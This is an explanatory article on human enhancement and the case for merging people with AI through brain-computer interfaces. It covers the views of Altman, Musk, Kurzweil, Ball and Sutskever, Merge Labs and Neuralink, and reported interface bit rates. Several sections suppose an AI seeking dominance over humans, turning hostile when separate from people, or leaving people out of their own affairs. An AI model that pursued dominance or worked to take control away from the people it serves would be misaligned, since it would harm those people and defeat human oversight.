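# Enhancing humans to keep pace with AI, and the objections to an enhancement race

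## Human enhancement, its critics and its supporters

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities beyond what health or normal functioning requires. Examples include a cyclist taking a banned drug to ride faster and a healthy student taking a prescription stimulant before an exam. Proposals for the future go further, with genetic changes that sharpen memory, brain implants that link a person to a computer, and lifespans of several hundred years. Philosophers have argued in earnest since the 1990s about whether anyone should want such changes.

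Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently changed the debate. Some technologists now argue that people will have to enhance themselves, perhaps by connecting their brains to AI, or fall behind machines that do most things better. Critics respond that no enhancement could keep up, that any enhancement that did would leave little of the original person, and that an enhancement race would draw in people who don't want to take part.

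### What counts as enhancement

In the philosophical literature, "enhancement" has a narrower meaning than "improvement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) uses it for biomedical interventions that take people "beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health". Corticosteroids that return an allergic person's breathing to normal are therefore therapy. Whether an intervention counts as enhancement almost always depends on its use rather than the technology. Surgery to strengthen an ankle treats one cyclist's injury and gives another a competitive edge. *Human Enhancement* concludes that almost any enhancement can reach the market as a treatment for somebody, which leaves regulators to worry about how healthy people use it afterwards.

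Philosophers define enhancement in two main ways, and the drug Ritalin illustrates the difference well. Doctors prescribe it to people with attention disorders. In *Debates Over the Definition of “Enhancement”*, the historian Michael Bess imagines a law student who takes it to concentrate, overtakes many classmates, and also begins to enjoy Mozart.

The functional definition of enhancement compares a person's abilities with what is normal for other people. In his short essay *Enhancement*, the legal scholar John Danaher gives the example of IQ, where the normal score is around 100 and a technology that raised someone's score to over 170 would plainly enhance that person. Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, a 2023 chapter on using AI to improve human thinking, add that an intervention also qualifies if it gives a person a capability that normal people lack altogether. On this view, Ritalin is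 an enhancement for a law student whose attention was already normal, but a treatment for a patient whose attention it brings up to normal.

Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed the rival, welfarist definition in 2011. Hirsch (2025), a medical ethicist, examines it in *Well-being and enhancement*. The three philosophers define an enhancement as any state of someone's biology or psychology that increases "the chance of leading a good life in the relevant set of circumstances". This definition does not depend on a norm. Ritalin enhances both the patient and the student if it will probably make their lives better, and neither if it only brings longer hours and worse sleep. Even a loss can be an enhancement, as when duller hearing makes life better for someone who lives with constant noise.

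Both definitions have problems. Norms are hard to establish, and they can sort people in ways that look arbitrary. Hirsch describes two short boys whose classmates bully them equally. Growth hormone counts as treatment for the boy with a hormonal disorder but as enhancement for the boy whose genes made him short. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, reports a similar case about two people with an IQ of 100, one of whom had an IQ of 150 before a head injury. The same boost would be therapy for the injured person and enhancement for the other. Vaccines are also hard to classify, since they protect health by adding an immunity that people don't normally have. Erler and Müller accept a hybrid class of "therapeutic enhancements".

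The welfarist definition avoids these puzzles but has problems of its own. Danaher complains that it includes virtually anything that leaves us slightly better off. Hirsch objects that it builds approval into the word while leaving well-being poorly defined. Hirsch's objection seems decisive for an argument about whether people *should* enhance themselves, because the definition ought not to settle that question in advance. The functional sense also fits the comparison with AI better, since that is a comparison of abilities. The welfarist clause about circumstances still applies, however, because a drug that makes someone a quicker bookkeeper improves her prospects only while people still pay for bookkeeping.

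### Tools, implants and the two directions of a brain-computer interface

Most people first experience thinking with AI through a chatbot on a screen, which the standard usage does not count as enhancement. Biomedical enhancements, such as drugs, implants and gene selection, act on the body or are part of it. Douglas distinguishes these from non-biomedical means, such as schools and computers, which increase what people can do without acting on their biology. Danaher draws much the same contrast between "internal" and "external" enhancements, and counts cars and books as external.

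Erler and Müller distinguish enhancement from tool use by asking whether the person's own functioning changes. A calculator gives the right product of two long numbers, but its owner is no better at arithmetic. They use "intellectual augmentation" as the wider term that covers both cases. They also acknowledge a challenge from the extended mind thesis, the idea that a tool someone relies on closely enough can become part of that person's mind. Someone with a good chatbot can already produce work far above his own ability, and whether he has kept up with AI or only used it depends on where one draws the line between enhancement and tool use.

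Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) might blur it. A BCI connects a brain directly to a computer, either through surgically implanted electrodes or through sensors outside the skull, which are safer but pick up less detail. Most BCIs only record brain activity, which software interprets so that a paralysed person can move a wheelchair, a robotic arm or the pointer on a tablet by thinking. A BCI can also work in the other direction, stimulating the brain electrically to change its activity. Erler and Müller described "bi-directional" interfaces, which do both, as still in research and development.

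The difference between reading from the brain and writing to it also matters for attention. The company BrainCo built a headband that reads electrical activity through the scalp and gives teachers data on how well pupils are concentrating. Some Chinese schools tried it, amid controversy, and critics doubted the claims made for it. If the headband works, it tells somebody that a pupil's attention has drifted. An interface that wrote to the brain could in principle stimulate it so that the pupil's attention drifted less.

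The difference between reading brain signals and writing them matters for merging with AI, which means joining human and machine thinking so closely that they act as one agent. A device that only reads may send a person's intentions to a computer faster than fingers can, but the computer's answer still has to come back through the eyes and ears.

### The three camps

In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Savulescu and Bostrom describe a debate with two poles and various groups in between that present their own position as the golden mean. They hoped that academic ethicists might still shape the debate before it became an ideological tug-of-war. Labels for the positions vary by author. In *The ethics of human enhancement*, Giubilini and Sanyal (2015) call them permissive, restrictive and conservative, which correspond roughly to transhumanist, moderate and bioconservative.

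Transhumanists think that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and that they are often right to do so. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) lists what transhumanists ask for: wide access to enhancement, broad discretion for adults over their own bodies, and normally a right for parents to choose enhancements for their future children. Taken far enough, enhancement could produce a "posthuman", a being with an indefinitely long healthy life and intellectual powers well above any living person's. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, traces this hope to Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, who in the 1790s expected science and social progress to advance together. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that humanity might split into those who altered themselves and those who did not. Transhumanists do not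 generally want to impose enhancement on anyone. Bostrom, himself an advocate, wants to avoid state-run eugenics and sees individual choice as the safeguard against it.

Bioconservatives hold that altering human nature by biotechnology is wrong or too dangerous, even when people choose it. The best known give different reasons. Leon Kass fears dehumanization, Francis Fukuyama the loss of equal dignity, Michael Sandel a drive for mastery over what we are given, and Jürgen Habermas the effect on children who learn that somebody designed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts what such writers want to protect into three groups: vulnerability, embodiment and species membership, and sociality. George Annas and his colleagues have called for treating inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. Almost none of these critics object to medicine, which is why the boundary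 between therapy and enhancement matters so much to them. As Douglas points out, people on both sides have seldom stated exactly what they conclude. "Against enhancement" might mean that every instance is wrong, or only that there is always a strong reason to refrain.

Moderates accept some forms of enhancement and reject others. Giubilini and Sanyal describe a middle group that is open to enhancement in particular spheres but worries about autonomy and fair distribution. Douglas notes that others treat the label "enhancement" as a reason to think harder before going ahead. The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws the sharpest line. He endorses moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", and rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that.

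"Moderate" enhancement covers more than the term suggests. Blackford points out that it would include an average runner whom gene modification gave the legs of an elite athlete, but not one who could run like a cheetah. The means of enhancement don't matter to Agar. According to a review of his *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a brain implant and a genetic change equally objectionable if they multiply a person's intellect a thousandfold. The reviewer was not persuaded and thought the whole topic too speculative for firm moral judgments.

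### AI as a third party

Until about 2015, people in this debate mostly compared enhanced humans with unenhanced ones. In 2005 Bostrom answered the fear that posthumans would enslave or kill everybody else by noting that the tallest ninety percent of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions are part of why they don't. He mentioned superintelligent machines once, as something that might raise a comparable concern in a few decades. Douglas's 2013 survey includes the worry that some people's enhancements would disadvantage others and start an arms race between individuals. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warned of an "enhanced rat race" among people, which depends on how fast the technology improves and whether they can update the enhancements they already have.

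In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that computers were doubling their performance every 18 months and might develop intelligence and take over. The Independent reported that he wanted genetic engineering to keep human intelligence ahead, along with connections between computers and the brain. According to a mailing-list post titled *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, the press had garbled an answer he gave to a magazine, in which he had called the direct connection to the brain urgent. His reported support for genetic engineering is therefore doubtful. The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, thought that Hawking was essentially right about how fast machine intelligence was accelerating.

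An argument that was an exception in 2001 has become the main case for many enthusiasts. Erler and Müller attribute to the entrepreneur Elon Musk the argument that AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. A transhumanist writing in The Hill suggests that trying to keep up with AI through enhancement may become one of the most important things people do. In 2005 Bostrom presented enhancement as a good that people should be free to choose, whereas those who make the newer argument present it as a defence.

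AI also complicates the usual remedies for unfair advantage. Danaher observes that a society can level down by taking the advantage away or level up by giving it to everyone, and he prefers levelling up. Levelling up works between people because it brings everyone roughly to where the best were, but it does not close a gap with machines that keep improving. A new drug needs years of trials, and embryo selection takes a generation to produce enhanced adults, whereas AI developers can replace a model within months. Someone could therefore be well above the human norm, and count as enhanced by any functional test, yet be further behind AI than her unenhanced parents ever were.

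AI has also changed a good deal since Erler and Müller wrote. Their examples of AI advisors included Siri, Alexa and automated financial planners, and their examples of superhuman performance were chess and Go programs. In December 2026, the strongest AI systems prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. They often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. Superhuman AI in the full sense would outperform the best humans at most or all mental tasks. Current systems outperform them at a growing number of tasks, but their abilities are uneven.

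### Four aims behind "keeping pace"

People who say that humanity must keep pace with AI can mean at least four things. The 2001 newspaper version of Hawking's remarks contained two of them. Genetic engineering was meant to keep biological systems "superior to electronic ones", and connecting computers to the brain was meant to keep the computers "tools under human control".

Matching AI is the strictest aim, and the only one that literally means keeping pace. It requires human abilities to grow as fast as the machines' do, for as long as the machines improve. It also matters for the moderate camp, because anyone who matches AI at something it already does far better than the best human has undergone radical enhancement by Agar's definition, whatever the method.

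Supervising AI takes less ability than matching it. An overseer has to understand what a system is doing well enough to catch errors and stop it, and checking work can be much easier than doing it. A mathematician can use a proof-checking program to confirm a proof that she could never have found. Other work is harder to check, such as long-range strategic advice whose results take ten years to appear. The ability a supervisor needs therefore varies by task, and better checking tools may help more than enhancing the supervisor's brain.

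Staying employable depends on what employers and customers will pay for. A nurse or a judge might keep a job without matching AI at anything, because the public wants a human in the role. A translator who matched AI could still lose her job if the software were cheaper. Employability also depends on other workers, since an enhancement that gets one applicant a job keeps another from getting it.

Another aim is for people to stay able to govern themselves, which means making individual decisions and taking part in collective ones with enough understanding for both to be their own. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller predict that machines will threaten to make people obsolete in moral deliberation as well as at work, and that this will strengthen the case for a real fusion of human and machine. But they expect ordinary AI tools to remain the norm for some time, because the technical obstacles to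 fusion are large.

Enhancement can work against self-government, however. One concern is that a company might program an AI advisor to nudge its users towards the company's interests. Danaher thinks the greatest ethical question may be who owns and controls the means of enhancement. A woman whose implant ran on a company's servers might match AI at mathematics and still have less say over her own life than a neighbour who refused the operation.

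## The case for merging with AI

The technologists who want people to merge with AI rarely lay out their reasoning step by step. Pieced together from what they have said and written since 2016, it goes roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI is coming.
2. Beings that are much less able than others lose control of their own future.
3. Nobody can stop the development of superhuman AI, or nobody will.
4. People can join with AI in time, before it leaves them behind.
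5. So people should join with it.

The advocates all accept premise 1 but differ over which of the others matters most. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relies mostly on premises 2 and 3. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, shares the fear in premise 2 but has a company that depends on premise 4. Ray Kurzweil needs little besides premise 4, because he would want to merge even if AI threatened nobody. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, starts from premise 3.

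### Two species that want the same thing

In *The Merge*, Altman (2017) imagines two species that both want something only one of them can have, in this case dominance of the planet "and beyond". He expects them to come into conflict. The way out is to stop being two species and become one team whose members care about each other, so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guesses, humanity will be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

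Altman assumes, without arguing for it, that an AI would want dominance, and the conflict depends on that assumption. His support for premise 3 is also weaker than it looks. He reasons that scientific advances eventually happen unless physics forbids them. That may well be true, but "eventually" could mean 2030 or 2130, and the date matters a great deal to anyone hoping to have a brain interface ready first. He ends by asking for worldwide coordination on the merge, so he evidently thinks people can still influence how it goes.

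### Musk and the slow human

Musk has argued publicly for merging with AI for ten years, and his reasons have changed more than his conclusion. In June 2016, according to Reuters' *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he told a technology conference that people would need "neural laces" in their brains to keep up with godlike computers. ScienceAlert quoted him as saying of the alternative, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat". He proposed adding a digital layer to the brain that would work with the cortex much as the cortex works with the limbic system, which governs drives and emotions. He founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, also in 2016.

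In February 2017 he estimated that a person typing communicates at about 10 bits per second and a computer at a trillion, Teslarati reported. These rates measure how much information a sender can convey each second, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

Musk made his fullest case for merging with AI that spring to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Musk argued that people get information out slowly, typing with two thumbs on a phone, and that if talking to them is too slow for an AI, it will go ahead without them. He also argued that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. In his view, a fast enough connection would make the AI part of the person, so that she would experience its answers as her own ideas and its objections as her own second thoughts. Urban admitted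 that he kept understanding this idea and then losing it again.

Urban also raised with Musk the objection that even a whole-brain interface would leave a vast gap between human and computer thinking speeds. Musk agreed that faster communication would not solve everything, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. He had ruled out genetics because a person takes twenty years to grow up. He guessed that people without disabilities could be using the device in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well it worked for disabled patients.

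In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* (2018), Musk replaced his earlier house cat analogy with one about the great apes. He said humans became much cleverer than other primates and pushed them into small corners of the world. He also gave a political reason for merging, which was to keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence. He returned to the speed argument in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he put a person's average output over a whole day below one bit per second. That August, Ma (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* that Neuralink's long-term goal was still closer symbiosis with AI through faster communication.

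Musk restated the argument on 23 September 2026, in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. According to a Chinese-language report, 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he said that an AI talking to a human would be like a human talking to a tree, and put peak human output at about 100 bits per second. The three figures he has given are compatible, since one describes typing, one a daily average and one a peak. He also said communication would be too slow even if AI were friendly and willing to serve people. This differs from his 2017 argument, in which the slow channel was dangerous because a separate AI might turn hostile.

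Musk's attitude to the alternative has softened too. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (October 2026) reported that he now thought humanity might count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success, though he still worried about safety. Altman had used the bootloader image to describe the fate that merging was supposed to prevent. Anyone who can see being the bootloader as a success has much less reason to insist on merging.

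### Arguments that do not need a hostile AI

Kurzweil has long predicted that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud and do part of their thinking there. He sees this as the next stage of human growth, and fear of AI plays little part in his case for it. On 2 September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported him saying that the point of being human is to reach new frontiers and "expand who we are", and that phones and other external devices slow down people's access to AI. Subsense wants people to inhale tiny particles that would travel to the brain, where a magnetic cap would use them to read and stimulate neurons. It is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a mock-up that didn't work.

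Because Kurzweil values expansion for its own sake, his argument doesn't need premises 2 and 3, and would still hold if superhuman AI were banned worldwide. But it gives no reason to merge to people who are content with the minds they have, whom the fear-based versions are meant to persuade.

Ball has a more ordinary worry, that the world will become too complicated to follow. In his early 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, he expects everyone to have AI assistants equivalent to a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. He expects these assistants to deal with one another in ways their owners don't understand in detail. He doubts that governments can prevent this. Software costs nothing to copy, so enforcing a hard limit would mean policing its distribution everywhere, by violence if necessary. The other ways he can think of are to put every AI data centre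 under a global institution or to destroy them. He concludes that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up.

Ball has a fairly mild merge in mind. He writes mostly about earphones, headsets and sensors that read brain activity through the scalp, and he allows that a better user interface might be enough. He admits that nobody knows whether these technologies would let people keep pace with AI, and he worries about whether anyone could opt out.

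In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made the case for merging that fits best with the aim of self-government. He imagined that everything goes well and every person has an AI that faithfully does her bidding. It earns her money, argues for her interests in politics and sends her a short report, and she tells it to keep up the good work. Sutskever thinks this is precarious because she no longer takes part in her own affairs. His answer is "Neuralink++", a link that would give her all of the AI's understanding, so that she was fully involved in whatever it was dealing with. He said twice that he doesn't like this solution.

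Sutskever argues that people could lose control of their future just by becoming comfortable, even if machines do exactly what their owners ask. Altman's argument and Musk's early ones, by contrast, assumed a hostile AI.

### Merge Labs and Neuralink

Altman has acted on his essay by co-founding Merge Labs, which announced itself on 15 January 2026 with 252 million dollars of seed funding. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* listed OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video-game executive Gabe Newell among the backers. Altman's co-founders are Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, colleagues from his identity-verification project World, and Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, scientists who work on reading the brain with ultrasound. According to the newsletter Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*, the company is a public benefit corporation,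 a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much it invested in Merge Labs, according to the magazine Dazed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the largest investment, at a valuation of 850 million dollars. Altman therefore leads the largest investor in Merge Labs, which he also co-founded. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes his role in the start-up as personal and adds that OpenAI will work with Merge Labs on AI models for science.

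Merge Labs defines its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI said it invested because brain interfaces will give people a more natural way to use AI. Neither statement mentions the conflict between two species that Altman described. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) is closer to his original argument, describing investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

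Merge Labs' founders hope to reach far more neurons than today's implants do, using ultrasound instead of pushing electrodes into brain tissue. Ultrasound can penetrate several centimetres into the brain, while electrodes typically reach a few millimetres. The company would also introduce proteins into neurons to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. According to Core Memory, delivering the proteins would presumably require a gene therapy, but no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain, and an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take "many years".

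Blania also thinks that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, may arrive very soon. If he is right on both counts, premise 4 is false in its plainest sense, because the AI will arrive well before the interface. Musk warned Urban about this order of events. A supporter could answer that advanced AI will speed up the research, as OpenAI itself expects, and that people can merge late. That may be so, but people who can still merge late will have lived beside more capable machines for years without losing control, which would make premise 2 less certain.

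Neuralink is further along, having implanted its device in people with paralysis, who use it to control computers. It eventually intends to offer everyone a symbiosis with AI. In January, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) that Musk planned to increase production so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent AI. She also reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such AI, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can raise their intelligence.

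### From having access to being able

Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that a person who has merged with AI is no longer much less able than AI. Advocates seldom defend this premise, perhaps because the word "merge" makes it sound true by definition. But an interface only gives the person access to AI. Hiring a brilliant lawyer doesn't teach a client law, and neither would a faster phone line to her. He could state his wishes and hear her advice sooner, but if the case depended on something he couldn't follow, he would still have to trust her.

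Wait But Why describes four levels of access, which Urban worked out with the writer Ramez Naam. At the first, someone wants a fact and the text appears in her mind. At the second, she knows it a moment later, as if she had remembered it. At the third, she can't tell what is stored in her brain from what is stored in the cloud. At the fourth, she can understand anything she likes in depth, as though she had read *Moby-Dick* and thought about it for years. Naam considered all four possible, but expected the last to take a very long time, if it ever came. The first level is a search engine without the screen, but Sutskever's proposal requires something like the fourth.

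Communication speed, which Musk emphasizes, doesn't explain the gap in ability between bonobos and humans. *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, by the Substack author mdserruya, points out that the two species take in and send out information at much the same rate, so humans aren't better at mathematics because they have a wider channel. A faster interface would also leave people far behind computers. On Musk's latest figures, a computer communicates ten billion times faster than a person at her peak, so an interface that made her a thousand times faster would still leave the computer ahead by a factor of ten million.

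Ball's essay suggests the best reply, though he wrote it for another purpose. Writing only gave people access to marks on a surface, yet it changed what they could think, because they could keep a long chain of reasoning in front of them and inspect it. Better access does sometimes become ability. But writers still did the reasoning themselves, whereas an AI that is far better at reasoning than its user will often finish the job before she has started. Ball thinks the human would still contribute tacit knowledge, the know-how people use without being able to put it into words, and that an AI reading her brain signals could draw on it. That would be a real contribution for as long as AI lacked such knowledge.

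Altman's essay similarly shifts between a weak and a strong sense of merging. He writes that the merge "has already started", and his evidence is that phones tell us what to do, feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He allows that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. If the weak kind counts, premise 4 is obviously true, since more than a billion people have AI in their pockets. But by Altman's own account, this kind has not given people more control, and he admits that he had a very hard time resisting the algorithms. His example of a merge under way is therefore one of people losing control to software, which the merge was meant to prevent. The strong kind might do better, but nobody has built it, and the success of phones and chatbots is no evidence that anyone will build it in time.

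Musk is more careful here. He told Axios that phones and computers already form a digital layer of the mind "in a weird way", but he had told Urban that integration over such a slow connection would be so weak that it was nearly pointless. He knows that his case depends on the strong merge. Journalists blur the difference more readily. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI fused into his brain while others use chat windows. The implant reads signals from the part of his brain that controls movement and lets him move a cursor. That is a great help to a man who had spent eight years tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth, but he still uses AI through a screen.

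Premises 3 and 4 are also hard to reconcile. Musk told Urban that the world shouldn't develop superintelligence too far ahead of a merged interface, which makes sense only if somebody can slow AI down. Otherwise, the interface will arrive in time only by luck. But if somebody can slow AI down, merging is one option among several, and its supporters have to show that it's better than the others. It doesn't help their case that Musk and Altman started OpenAI together. In 2015 Musk had told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all. Two years later he said his warnings had had no effect, so he would try to help develop it well, and each person who reasons this way makes premise 3 a little truer.

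The advocates are still right about several things. Musk's comparison to apes is a fair warning, because humans took over most of the apes' habitat without hating them. He is also right that genetic enhancement is too slow to keep pace with AI, and that typing with two thumbs is a poor way to direct a machine that works in milliseconds. That last point supports building better interfaces whether or not anyone merges with AI. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a researcher in 2027 who glances at a plot for ten seconds while a headband turns her confusion about its labels into an instruction for her AI. Bashkansky writes that she no longer has to keep up with the AI as she would with a brilliant coworker, because it has become an extension of her.

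If the headband works, the researcher will correct her AI sooner and more often. That would help her supervise it, which is one of the more modest things people mean by keeping pace. But she will still be correcting things she already understands, such as the labels on a plot she can read. When the AI shows her a result she can't understand, the headband will detect her confusion quickly but won't help her understand the result.

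## What a brain-computer interface can add

Some paralysed people can now use a brain implant to control a computer about as fast as most people do with a mouse. Merging with AI would take far more, including a way to send large amounts of information back into the brain. The measurements available in late 2026 give a fair idea of how much more.

### From a neuron to a cursor

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A fine electrode in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, picks up a small change in voltage whenever a nearby neuron fires. Neuralink's implant, the N1, has 1,024 electrodes, which a surgical robot threads into the region that controls movement. According to the investment firm Social Capital, a chip in the implant compresses the spike data and sends it by Bluetooth to a phone or computer. The user spends about 20 minutes imagining movements, such as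 squeezing a hand, while software called a decoder matches firing patterns to the movements. The decoder can then turn new patterns into cursor movements dozens of times a second.

The decoder detects attempts to move, and someone has to decide what each movement stands for. *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* (Morales, 2026) describes a man who plays on a PlayStation 5 by imagining finger taps and hand slides, which the software converts into controller commands. Typing can work similarly. In a trial described in Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*, two participants attempted finger movements, a decoder turned the brain activity into letters, and a predictive language model corrected the text. One participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. For speech, surgeons put the electrodes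 in areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx, and the user tries to talk. A language model usually helps here too, so some of the fluency in these demonstrations comes from software that could predict much of the sentence for anyone.

Many electrodes never pick up a useful signal. Hahn (2025) reviewed 20 years of recordings from the academic BrainGate trials and found that, on average, the first 14 participants' implants detected spikes on about 36% of their electrodes. That figure declined by only 7% during enrollment, which lasted 7.6 years for one participant. The signals also drift from day to day, so the decoder makes more mistakes until the user recalibrates it. To reduce the need for recalibration, Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reports that some decoders then lasted for weeks instead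 of days. Some users cut their calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes an academic model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings.

### Signals into the brain

An interface can also send signals into the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around it fire. Doctors already use this stimulation to interrupt epileptic seizures as they begin and to treat Parkinson's disease with pulses that adapt to the patient's brain activity. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) also cites an experiment in which stimulation gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch and improved his control of it.

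Attempts to restore sight with eye implants have gone badly. In some kinds of blindness the light-sensitive cells die but the optic nerve survives, so several companies implanted electrodes in the eye and controlled them with a camera. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that every patient remained legally blind after decades of effort, and that the main companies went out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Neuralink wants to bypass the eye with Blindsight, an implant that stimulates the visual cortex. In January 2026 it was waiting for regulators to allow a human trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and Musk expected the first images to look like early Atari graphics.

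These devices deliver a pulse, a touch or a patch of light, but not a fact or an idea, and the N1 only sends data out of the brain. Part of Musk's argument is that an AI's answer would arrive as the user's own thought, but no working device does this.

### Ultrasound instead of electrodes

Ultrasound reaches deeper than electrodes, so the device that Merge Labs plans could in principle follow activity across much more of the brain. That would be useful for merging with AI, since reasoning involves far more of the brain than the strip of cortex that moves a hand.

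Electrodes record brain activity faster and in more detail than ultrasound. They detect single spikes within milliseconds, whereas ultrasound usually tracks blood flow, which changes a second or more after the neurons do. *Think Fast*, by Paradromics, a Texan company with its own implant, shows why delay matters. A Super Mario game ran smoothly with no added delay, became clumsy at a fifth of a second and was unplayable at half a second. How Merge Labs' ultrasound approach compares with electrodes will depend largely on how quickly the proteins it plans to add to neurons respond. The company appears to have published no results from people yet, so the comparison is based on physics and the company's plans.

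### The achieved bit rate

Engineers compare interfaces by their information rate, in bits per second. Picking one item out of a thousand takes about ten bits. Neuralink's participants play a game, Webgrid, in which they move the cursor to a target square in a large grid and select it. Neuralink scores them with a formula from the Stanford neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy and his colleagues, which ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* explains:

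achieved bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time

N is the number of targets. The formula subtracts one from N because one target counts as a delete key. Each wrong selection cancels a right one, and the score can't fall below zero, so clicking at random scores zero.

On a 35-by-35 grid, which has 1,225 squares, each selection is worth log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits. A player who makes 70 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in a minute has 66 net selections, or 1.1 a second, and 1.1 × 10.26 gives roughly 11.3 bits per second. The public version of the game has 900 squares, so each selection is worth 9.81 bits and the same score takes 69 net selections a minute.

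The size of the grid affects the score more when the grid is small. At the same 1.1 selections a second, a player choosing among 30 keys would score only 5.3 bits per second. A high score on a large grid therefore doesn't necessarily mean fast typing.

### Cursor speeds

The best of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, reached 4.61 in early 2024. By July he had reached 9.51, although only about 15% of his electrodes still worked after some threads pulled out.

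In early October 2026 Neuralink reported 11.32 bits per second for one participant. The news coverage doesn't give the size of the grid, but either of the two sizes above implies a little over one correct choice a second. Tesla North puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second, so someone with an implant can now match or beat them. That is a large gain for a person who can't move their hands. For a healthy person it is worth an operation only if the rate keeps climbing, because a Neuralink employee has already scored 17.1 on the same kind of test.

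In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk predicted that the data rate would reach 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a million within five years. Neuralink's record has risen by less than a fifth in the two years since. That is a short period, and the company spent part of it on stability and other uses, but so far the record has risen more slowly than he forecast.

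Devices that need no surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that the Brainfingers device reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, against 4.8 to 6.4 for the mouse. The study used a different formula, so its numbers can't be compared with Neuralink's, but the mouse was more than ten times faster than the interface under the same conditions. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes, as Dean Ball partly does, to merge with AI through a headset.

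### Speech

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced results from VOICE, its trial for people who have lost the ability to speak. One participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 5.8% of words wrong. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the company plans to enrol about six people and will judge the trial mainly on safety over the first year. Neuralink hasn't explained whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was repeating prepared sentences, which is usually easier than conversation.

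Other teams had already reached similar speeds. 江流川 (2026) notes in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that in 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with a 23.8% error rate on a vocabulary of the same size, and a San Francisco team reached 78 words a minute. Neuralink's clearest improvement is therefore its accuracy at that speed.

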